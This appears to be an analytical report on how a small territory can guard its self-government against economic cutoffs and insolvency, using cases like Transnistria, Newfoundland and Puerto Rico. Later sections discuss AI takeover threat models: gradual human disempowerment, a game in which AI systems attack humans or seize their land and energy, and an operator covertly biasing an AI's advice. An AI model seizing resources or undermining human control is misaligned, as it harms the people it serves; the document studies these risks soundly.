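Transnistria is a strip of land that broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s. It has fewer than half a million people, and no UN member recognises it as a state. For many years the Russian company Gazprom sent it gas that Transnistria did not pay for. The gas heated homes very cheaply, supplied a steelworks, and fuelled a large power station whose electricity Transnistria sold to the rest of Moldova.

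On 1 January 2025, the contract for carrying Russian gas across Ukraine expired. Gazprom could have sent gas through Turkey and the Balkans instead, but it refused, saying Moldova owed it $709 million. An audit commissioned by Moldova had recognised less than $9 million of that debt. Transnistrian homes lost their central heating and hot water. Nearly all factories except food producers stopped work, and power cuts grew to as much as eight hours a day.

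The rest of Moldova lost its main source of electricity on the same day, but it could buy power from Romania. Household electricity prices there rose by about 75 percent, but households still had electricity. Transnistria had no comparable alternative because no other supplier would give it free gas and it could not afford the market price.

The European Union paid for €20 million of emergency gas for Transnistria from the beginning of February. It then offered another €60 million on conditions that included higher gas prices for consumers. Transnistria was able to turn this down only because it had Russian credit, which it used to buy gas from a Hungarian trader.

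The example territory could fall into the same position if an outside firm offered to supply its 10 billion kilowatt-hours of imported electricity for free. That would save $1 billion a year at first. But residents would probably install electric heating and build factories that made sense only with free electricity, and the firm could end the arrangement in a day. If the territory accepted, it would be safer to keep charging residents the full price and save the $1 billion for its own generators.

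### Revenue that passes through the neighbour's hands

Israel collects customs duties and value-added tax on goods bound for the Palestinian territories. Under the 1994 Paris Protocol, it is supposed to pass the money to the Palestinian Authority every month, minus a 3 percent fee. These payments normally make up about two-thirds of the Authority's revenue.

Israel has many times withheld the taxes it collects for the Palestinian Authority. When the Authority applied to join the International Criminal Court in January 2015, Israel withheld about $127 million a month until the spring. In 2019 it began deducting what the Authority paid to prisoners and to the families of people killed while attacking Israelis. Israel argued that these payments rewarded violence, while the Authority called the deductions theft. The Authority refused the reduced transfers for about eight months, then accepted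 them because it could not pay its staff in full.

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel also deducted the money that the Authority would have spent in Gaza. In February 2025 the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, issued a decree ending the old system of prisoner payments, but full transfers did not resume, and from May 2025 Israel passed on nothing. By late 2025, Palestinian officials put the total withheld at around $4 billion, and the Authority was paying many employees little more than half their salaries.

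A neighbour that stops exports to the territory loses some profit, but one that withholds revenue it collects for the territory has more cash. The main restraint on Israel is indirect. Its security officials have warned that Israel would have to deal with the consequences if the Palestinian Authority collapsed.

Lesotho and Eswatini have a friendlier arrangement with South Africa but still have trouble with their budgets. They belong to the Southern African Customs Union, in which South Africa and four smaller countries pool their customs and excise duties. South Africa manages the pool, and the sharing formula gives the smaller members much more than they would collect alone. In a typical year, the pool supplies between a third and a half of each government's revenue in Lesotho and Eswatini.

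This money can fall sharply even if South Africa threatens no one. After the 2008 financial crisis reduced the region's imports, Eswatini's share fell by around 60 percent in a single year, and its government struggled to pay salaries. More recently the share roughly doubled, from about 5.8 billion emalangeni in 2022/23 to about 11.8 billion the next year. Shares depend on forecasts that members correct two years later, so if a forecast is too high, a government can have to repay money it has already spent.

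The territory can avoid both problems fairly cheaply by collecting its own import duties. If it charged a 10 percent duty on the $4 billion of goods it imports each year, it would raise $400 million. Running its own customs posts might cost $40 million a year, a tenth of that revenue, and would prevent the neighbour from withholding any of the money.

### Services that a supplier can switch off

A supplier of connected machines or software can disable what a customer already has, while a closed border only stops new deliveries. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. The dealer locked the machines remotely, and they would not start when they reached Chechnya.

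An innocent customer can be cut off in the same way. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions that India had not joined. Nayara found another email provider and sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. The Indian court had some influence over Microsoft because the company has a large business in India. A court in the example territory would have much less influence over a supplier unless the supplier kept valuable property there.

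Hirschman's test gives very different results depending on the technology. Withholding new computer chips does little damage at first, because the old ones keep working. If 8 percent of them fail each year, two-thirds will still be running after five years, though they will be far slower than the new chips outside. The territory would probably need decades to make its own advanced chips, but it would have years of warning.

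The territory has less time to respond when the neighbour cuts off maintenance. A water pump might run for months without its manufacturer's help and then need a part that works only after the manufacturer enters a code. In Poland, security researchers reported in 2023 that software in some trains made by Newag had disabled the trains after they spent time in competitors' workshops. Newag denied responsibility. Whoever was responsible, the operators could not run trains they owned until somebody found a way around the software.

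Online software can stop within seconds, and replacing it may take a year or more if the supplier also holds the customer's records. An AI service can stop just as quickly, but a harder problem is that its operator can change the advice it gives without stopping the service. Suppose the territory's government and firms use one AI system to choose suppliers, and its operator adjusts it to favour certain companies. If this raises import prices by 2 percent, residents lose $120 million a year and may never notice. A system that drafts laws or teaches children could do harm that would not appear in any financial accounts.

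Local hosting protects best against a cutoff when developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But a downloaded copy gradually goes out of date, and it may have hidden faults from its training. For important decisions, the government could compare the model's answers with those of systems from unrelated developers. The systems might share a fault, but one operator could not secretly change all of them.

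The territory could also practise being cut off by disconnecting itself from outside networks for one week a year. This would show which hospitals, pumps and payment systems had come to depend on those networks. With $2 billion of digital and medical services imported each year, a week without them would cost about $40 million, plus the damage from any failures. Hospitals could keep an emergency connection open and record each time they used it.

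### When institutions stop needing people

In all these cases, the stronger side still needed people. France needed voters, and Moldova needed workers who could heat their homes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why economies and governments serve human interests at all. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems take over those roles, that reason weakens, even if nobody intends harm.

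Citizens would still have votes and consumers would still have money, but both could lose their influence. Companies that earned most of their income from machines would pay less attention to human customers and could lobby for laws that suited machine production. AI systems might also produce most news and entertainment, and people might come to see their own loss of influence as normal. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another, so humans could permanently lose control without any single moment of takeover.

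The argument is qualitative and doesn't establish how quickly any of this would happen. Pensioners in rich countries, for instance, keep a great deal of political power long after they stop working. But they vote alongside working relatives, whom the state still needs.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the territory would lose its outside sympathisers as well as its bargaining power. No committee like Portmann's would speak up for the territory's residents if human legislators no longer decided anything important.

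The territory's own government might also stop needing its residents. The example territory gets $4 billion a year from its fund and leases, and most of this would arrive even if residents stopped working. Officials who controlled that money could run the government without much cooperation from the public. One protection is to pay the whole $4 billion out to residents in equal shares and then tax some of it back, so officials have to ask residents for money every year. Residents could still vote carelessly, but they would see how much money they were giving up.

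### Whether trade would keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that trade could give AI systems a lasting reason to leave humans alone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start with humans and AI systems whose goals conflict and who cannot make binding agreements. Each side can attack the other or ignore it, with these illustrative payoffs:

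| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side leaves it alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by leaving each other alone.

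A peace treaty would not prevent a surprise attack, because no court would be left to punish a successful attacker. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack, and the trade can continue.

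This calculation treats a deal in the distant future as being as valuable as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the impatience is mild. If each deal is worth 1 percent less today than the one before it, an endless series of deals is worth only 300, far less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the value falls by less than about 0.06 percent per deal.

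Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in their model, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike first. They acknowledge this and argue that granting rights would help by signalling peaceful intentions.

Salib and Goldstein support the idea that trade promotes peace with evidence from human conflicts. One review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But both sides in these cases had a good deal to lose, so the evidence is less relevant to a neighbour that would lose five cents in every million dollars.

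Salib and Goldstein accept much of the objection that the stronger side will respect such rights only while it gains from them. They write that if humans had nothing left to offer, the AI systems' best strategy would again be to seize what humans own. Trade in land and materials would delay this only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted. An AI that was short of energy might take over all power production and "let humans starve in the dark". But they think human work could stay useful for a long time if chips are scarcer than energy, and that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could fight humans with almost no loss to itself.

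Rising rents can make a territory worth seizing even if its neighbour becomes no more powerful. Suppose the digital economy acts as one decision-maker and considers seizing the example territory's land. It would save $1 billion a year in rent, which is worth $20 billion at 5 percent interest. It would lose $600 million a year in profit on sales to residents, worth $12 billion, and the fighting would destroy $10 billion of its own buildings. Peace is better by $2 billion. If market rents double, the territory becomes richer, but its land is then worth $40 billion and seizing it is better by $18 billion.

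A digital economy with many separate owners might be more restrained, since most of them would gain nothing from the seizure and might worry about their own property. But one powerful institution can ruin an arrangement that benefits everyone else. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of rich merchants it suspected of being secret Jews. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portugal, and the king and nobles, who had good reason to want the trade, could do little to stop the Inquisition.

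### What protection costs

The territory can make a stoppage less damaging for itself or more expensive for the neighbour. These invented figures compare four ways of doing so in the example territory.

| Protection | Cost, $ million a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of essential imports in storage | 135 | Runs out |
| Three suppliers of digital and medical services instead of one | 100 | Suppliers may share an owner or a legal system |
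| 2,000 repair workers | 80 | Cannot make advanced parts |
| A cheap power-line crossing for the neighbour | 100 | The neighbour may seize it |

The stockpile covers imports that residents can't do without, such as medicines, fuel and spare parts, which are assumed to total $1.5 billion a year. Six months' worth costs $750 million. The territory gives up $60 million a year by holding that money in goods instead of a fund that earns 8 percent, and it spends another $75 million a year replacing the tenth of the stock that spoils. The stockpile would have been enough for the few weeks of border checks that Monaco faced, but not for a dispute as long as the Palestinian one. Some goods, such as insulin, have to stay cold, so the store needs its own power supply.

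Using three suppliers costs an extra $100 million if the territory loses a 5 percent bulk discount on $2 billion of services. Each supplier must be able to take over quickly, so records must be in a format that all three can read. Having three suppliers gives little protection if they all rent computers from the same company or obey the same government. Moldova could turn to Romanian companies in 2025 because they did not take orders from Gazprom.

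Repair workers on $40,000 a year cost $80 million in wages, though most of that stays in the territory. Suppose a fifth of the territory's 10,000 water pumps break down each year. Without repairs, about 5,100 would still work after three years, compared with about 8,600 if local workers could fix three-quarters of the breakdowns. The workers need manuals, tools and software that the manufacturer can't lock, and the territory should demand these before it signs the purchase contract. Repair capacity is probably the best value of the four, because it helps in any kind of stoppage and is also useful when there isn't one.

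An asset that the neighbour values gives it a reason not to start a dispute. Monaco now provides 55,000 jobs, which the French Foreign Ministry's *Political and Economic relations* (2026) counts among France's strategic economic interests. A digital economy would not benefit from jobs, but it might value a power line across the territory that saved it $300 million a year. If the territory charged the full $300 million, the neighbour would lose nothing by giving up the crossing. If it charged $200 million, the neighbour would lose $100 million a year by giving up the crossing, and the territory would in effect be paying that amount for the neighbour's restraint.

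Valuable assets can also attract soldiers. In January 1986 South Africa almost completely closed its border with Lesotho, which was sheltering opponents of apartheid, and within three weeks the Lesotho army had overthrown the government. That October the new rulers signed a treaty to sell South Africa water from dams in Lesotho's mountains. Lesotho has earned royalties since deliveries began in the late 1990s, and South Africa's industrial heartland has come to rely on the water. When South African troops entered Lesotho during a political crisis in 1998, one of their first targets was the Katse Dam, where they killed Lesotho soldiers guarding it.

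Salib and Goldstein mention rigging resources to be destroyed if a conqueror seizes them. That might deter a seizure, but an accident or a false alarm could destroy a dam that supplies residents' water. It is safer to offer something that works only if residents keep cooperating, though a neighbour that can do nearly everything itself may not want many such things.

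## Testing for insolvency and what it would cost

The territory could go broke without any hostile act by its neighbour. The example territory's accounts balance exactly, with the fund supplying $3 billion of the $6 billion a year that residents spend on imports, so any lasting change for the worse would start to use up the fund. A designer can calculate in advance how long the money would last.

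### How long the fund would last

A $100 billion fund can pay for $3 billion of imports forever if it earns 8 percent and import prices rise by 5 percent a year. If the first withdrawal is too large for that, the fund lasts T years, where

F = W/(r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T]

As before, F is the fund, W the first year-end withdrawal, r the return and g the growth in import prices. The part in square brackets removes the cost of every year after T. Solving for T gives

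T = ln[1 − F(r − g)/W] / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + r)]

Suppose energy and materials double in price, so the first withdrawal has to be $5 billion. Then T = ln(0.4)/ln(0.972), and the fund lasts about 32 years.

| Lasting change | First withdrawal, $ billion | Return | Fund lasts | Imports affordable forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8% | Forever | 100% |
| Returns fall | 3 | 7% | 58 years | 83% |
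| Exports halve | 4 | 8% | 49 years | 83% |
| Exports halve and returns fall | 4 | 7% | 37 years | 67% |
| Energy and materials double | 5 | 8% | 32 years | 75% |
| All three | 6 | 7% | 21 years | 50% |

In the last row, the import bill is $8 billion. Exports and leases bring in $1 billion each, and the fund can safely pay $2 billion, so the territory can afford only half of its imports.

The three changes together are less likely than any one of them. A slump in the digital economy would reduce exports and returns but probably make energy cheaper, while a boom would make energy more expensive but probably raise returns. The worst case for the territory is a boom whose profits go mostly to private companies the fund doesn't own.

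The formula also ignores the possibility that residents will use less energy and materials as prices rise. If they cut their use by a quarter after the price doubled, the fund would last 49 years instead of 32. But the formula may also overstate how long the fund will last, because it assumes that exports and leases keep up with import prices and that returns are the same every year. A single 20 percent loss in the first year, with no recovery, would turn a fund that lasts forever into one that lasts about 48 years.

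The formula also leaves out how people would react once they expected insolvency. Residents might leave early to claim their shares, and lenders would raise their interest rates or refuse to lend. The neighbour could cut off supplies at any time, however much was left in the fund.

### Working back from failure

A designer can also start from failure and work out what would cause it. The territory stays solvent indefinitely only if

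F(r − g) ≥ imports − exports − leases

In the example territory, both sides equal $3 billion, so there is no margin. A $150 billion fund could safely pay $4.5 billion a year. The territory could then survive a 75 percent rise in energy and materials prices, a fall in exports to $500 million, or a fall in returns to 7 percent, but not more than one of these. If energy and materials prices rose by only 25 percent and exports also fell by 25 percent, the territory would fail at any return below about 7.7 percent.

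Lasting forever is a demanding standard, and a designer might accept 30 years on the assumption that people could adapt in that time. Even the $100 billion fund is fairly strong by that standard. It would last 30 years if the cost of energy and materials rose by up to 113 percent, if exports disappeared, or if returns fell to about 4 percent, assuming in each case that nothing else changed.

### Warning signs

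The fund's dollar value is a poor guide to its health. When all three changes happen together, the fund grows for the first four years, to about $102 billion, because it earns more than the territory withdraws. But withdrawals rise every year.

| Measure | Before the changes | Ten years after all three |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $100 billion | $95 billion |
| Years of imports it could buy at current prices | 16.7 | 7.3 |
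| Next withdrawal, as a share of the fund | 3% | 10.3% |
| Share it could safely pay out | 3% | 2% |

A treasurer who reported only the first row would have little to explain, although the fund would be empty in another 11 years.

Borrowing can hide the problem for longer. Suppose exports halve and the territory borrows the missing $1 billion a year at 8 percent instead of withdrawing more from the fund. If the gap grows by 5 percent a year and the territory also borrows to pay the interest, it owes $67 billion after 20 years. The next year's interest is $5.4 billion, slightly more than the combined income from exports and leases.

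Economists call a debt sustainable if a government can keep paying it without an implausibly large correction to its budget. To stop debt from growing faster than the economy, a government needs a budget surplus, before interest, of

d × (i − n)/(1 + n)

where d is debt as a share of GDP, i is the interest rate and n is the growth rate of the economy. A government that owes 100 percent of GDP at 6 percent interest, with 2 percent growth, needs a surplus of 3.9 percent of GDP every year.

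The IMF uses projections of this kind to judge small states. Under IMF (2024) guidance, staff should test a country's debt against shocks such as natural disasters and commodity price changes. The tests normally cover 20 years for low-income countries and can cover 30 for others. Staff should count the debts of state companies, since a small state would probably have to rescue those companies. According to the World Bank, 14 small island states are at high risk of debt distress, mainly because their debts exceed safe levels in these tests.

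The IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) proposed tracking two more measures: interest as a share of revenue excluding grants, and the total a government has to borrow each year relative to GDP. It also proposed separating the risk that a government will have trouble making payments from the risk that its debt is unsustainable. The two institutions approved a revised framework in September and expect to use it from the second half of 2027, according to allAfrica (2026).

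These tests produce many false alarms. Every country that fell into debt distress under the current framework had recently been rated high-risk, but only about 5 percent of high-risk ratings were followed by distress within two years. Some countries may have avoided distress by acting on the warning. CETEx's *Debt sustainability frameworks climate and nature action* (2025) also found large errors in the IMF's debt projections, which underlie these tests. The territory should still prefer an oversensitive test, because an unnecessary spending cut is easier to reverse than a loss of self-government.

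Even without a forecast, it is clear that a government is in trouble if it borrows every year for ordinary spending, promises particular revenues to lenders, or can't publish audited accounts on time.

### How Newfoundland lost its parliament

Newfoundland showed the first two of these signs before it gave up self-government in 1934. It had about 260,000 people in 1921 and depended mainly on cod. According to the Newfoundland Royal Commission's *Amulree Report* (1933), the government took in an average of 9.25 million Canadian dollars a year between 1920 and 1932 and spent $11.25 million. It borrowed every year, partly to cover the gap and partly for projects such as roads and a dry dock that never paid for themselves.

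Newfoundland's debt grew from $43 million in 1920 to almost $101 million in 1933, over twelve times its annual revenue. Interest took about 65 percent of revenue. Yet lenders gave no warning until it was too late. In 1930 Newfoundland borrowed $5 million for 25 years at 5 percent interest. In 1931 it tried to borrow $8 million and received no offers.

The government then gave up control of its revenue to get smaller loans. Four Canadian banks lent it $2.2 million on condition that customs duties, about three-quarters of its revenue, went into an account used first to pay interest on the debt. Imperial Oil bought $1.75 million of bonds and received a monopoly on petroleum products, which fishermen needed for their boats. By the winter of 1932–33, a quarter of the population lived on public relief, usually worth no more than $1.80 a month per person.

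Prime Minister Frederick Alderdice proposed to pay only part of the interest. Canada feared for its banks and its dollar, which Newfoundland also used, while Britain feared for the empire's credit, according to Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*. The two countries instead paid two-thirds of the interest due on 1 January 1933. In return, Newfoundland had to accept a royal commission on its future and promise to support whatever the commission recommended.

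None of the three commissioners was a Newfoundlander, and British officials had drafted the main recommendation before the commission reported. The recommendation was that Britain guarantee the debt at a lower interest rate if Newfoundland suspended self-government. Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *The Newfoundland Royal Commission 1933* calls this arrangement a disguised default. At Britain's request, Alderdice held no election or referendum. The legislature asked for the constitution to be suspended, and in February 1934 a governor and six appointed commissioners took over.

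The royal commission blamed waste and corrupt politicians. Most historians now think it exaggerated the corruption and gave too little weight to the First World War and the Depression. The commission's own figures also suggest that Newfoundland's revenue in 1932–33 would have covered all its spending except interest on the debt, with almost $2 million to spare.

Alderdice's plan to default would have cut the interest rate to 3 percent and saved about $2.2 million a year. The British plan, under which Newfoundland gave up its parliament, saved a similar amount. But Britain also guaranteed the new bonds and paid grants to cover later deficits, which nobody would have done after a default.

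The new government was supposed to be temporary. Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *The Commission of Government, 1934-1949* reports that the government needed London's permission for any major policy, including the budget. In 1948, 52 percent of voters chose joining Canada over governing themselves again. Newfoundland became a Canadian province the next year and never regained its independence.

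### Puerto Rico's oversight board

When Puerto Rico ran out of money, it kept its elected government but lost the final say over its budget. By 2016 the US territory's government and public companies owed more than $70 billion. The government's main revenue was about $9 billion a year, though some of the debt was owed by companies with their own income. Puerto Rico could not use the bankruptcy law that covers American cities. It had passed its own law to let public companies reduce their debts, but the US Supreme Court struck that law down in June 2016.

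Later that month Congress passed PROMESA, which created a Financial Oversight and Management Board with seven voting members, all appointed by the US president. Puerto Rico's governor sits on the board but can't vote, and Puerto Rico has to pay the board's costs. The board approves budgets and multi-year financial plans, represents Puerto Rico's government in a special bankruptcy process, and can ask a federal court to cancel laws that conflict with its plans. In 2022 Puerto Rico's legislature gave private-sector workers more holiday and sick leave. The board sued, and a judge annulled the law in 2023.

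The legislature still had some bargaining power because the main debt settlement required new bonds, which the legislature had to approve. It approved them in 2021 on condition that retired workers' pensions were not cut, and the board dropped the cuts it had wanted.

That settlement took effect in 2022 and reduced about $33 billion of bonds and other claims to roughly $7 billion. The board puts Puerto Rico's current total debt at $37 billion, according to *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained* (Morales, 2026). *PROMESA at 10* (Slavin, 2026) reports that many observers think the debt and the budget have improved but the economy's direction and the political culture have not. Atiles (2026), in *Control Board Colonialism*, expects conditions to keep getting worse unless someone addresses the structural problems that led to PROMESA.

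Puerto Rico's oversight board can close only after the territory has balanced its budget for four consecutive years and can borrow at reasonable rates. In July 2026 the board still considered the latest budget balanced but was waiting for audited accounts (Caro González, *Last minute budget changes wouldn’t derail the Fiscal Oversight Board’s exit*, 2026). In November it was reviewing a Puerto Rico Supreme Court decision that cancelled the extension of a contract to run the power grid (FOMB, *PR Supreme Court decision on LUMA*, 2026).

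Puerto Ricans also have little influence over who sits on the board. President Trump dismissed most of its members in 2025. Three accepted their dismissal, and as of August he had not replaced them (Delgado, 2026, *Donald Trump leaves three financial Oversight Board seats vacant*). In September a court permanently blocked the removal of three others (Delgado, 2026, *The Financial Oversight and Management Board may have gained stability*). The choice of members could affect how much Puerto Rico pays, since a board friendlier to bondholders might offer them more of what the power company owes.

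Emigration made Puerto Rico's debt harder to repay. The island's population fell by about 12 percent between 2010 and 2020, which by itself would raise the debt per remaining resident by 13 percent. The self-governing human territory could protect itself from this by not borrowing heavily.

### Comparing safeguards

A borrowing limit protects self-government most directly, because a government without debts has no creditors to obey. The example territory might limit interest payments to 5 percent of its income from exports and leases, or $150 million a year, which is enough for about $1.9 billion of debt at 8 percent interest. The territory could still borrow after a drought and stay far below Newfoundland's 65 percent.

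Such limits are easy to get around. Puerto Rico's constitution capped payments on government-backed bonds at 15 percent of revenue, but officials borrowed through public companies and a separate agency that sold bonds backed by sales tax. The territory's limit would have to cover every public body, as the IMF's debt analysis tries to do. An independent auditor should check compliance, and residents should be able to sue if the government breaks the limit.

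If the territory borrows under its own law, its legislature and courts decide how to handle a default. Greece used this power in 2012. Most of its bonds were under Greek law, so parliament changed the rules to let a large majority of bondholders accept losses on behalf of everyone. Some holders of bonds under foreign law refused the deal and were paid in full.

But home law helps only if no higher authority can overrule it, as the US Supreme Court did with Puerto Rico's. Lenders also charge for the risk, though an extra percentage point on $1.9 billion of debt would cost the territory $19 million a year, which is cheap protection. Home-law debt is more dangerous if local banks hold most of it. *IMF越来越关心“国内债”，发展中国家的债务问题变了吗？* (Huang, 2026) describes IMF research which found that restructuring domestic debt usually causes larger and longer losses of output and lending than restructuring foreign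 debt.

Automatic spending cuts work earlier than the other two safeguards. A law could reduce payments from the fund whenever they exceeded a safe level. Nobody knows future returns or import prices, so the law would have to rely on cautious averages, and it might force residents to give up imports during a slump that soon ended. The IMF recommends that small states' budget rules allow for large shocks but include a credible path back to the original targets.

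The territory could afford a short delay in cutting imports. If all three changes hit the example territory and it cut imports immediately, it could afford half its previous imports forever. Waiting two years to see whether prices recovered would reduce that share to 48 percent, and waiting ten years would reduce it to 40 percent. The law could therefore allow a two-year pause, followed by cuts that the assembly could stop only with a large majority.

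Early cuts would also leave enough money for essentials, which cost $1.5 billion a year before the changes and would cost at most $3 billion if their prices doubled. A territory that cut imports immediately could still spend $4 billion a year at those prices. If it waited until the fund was empty, it would have only $2 billion and might have to borrow to buy essentials such as insulin.
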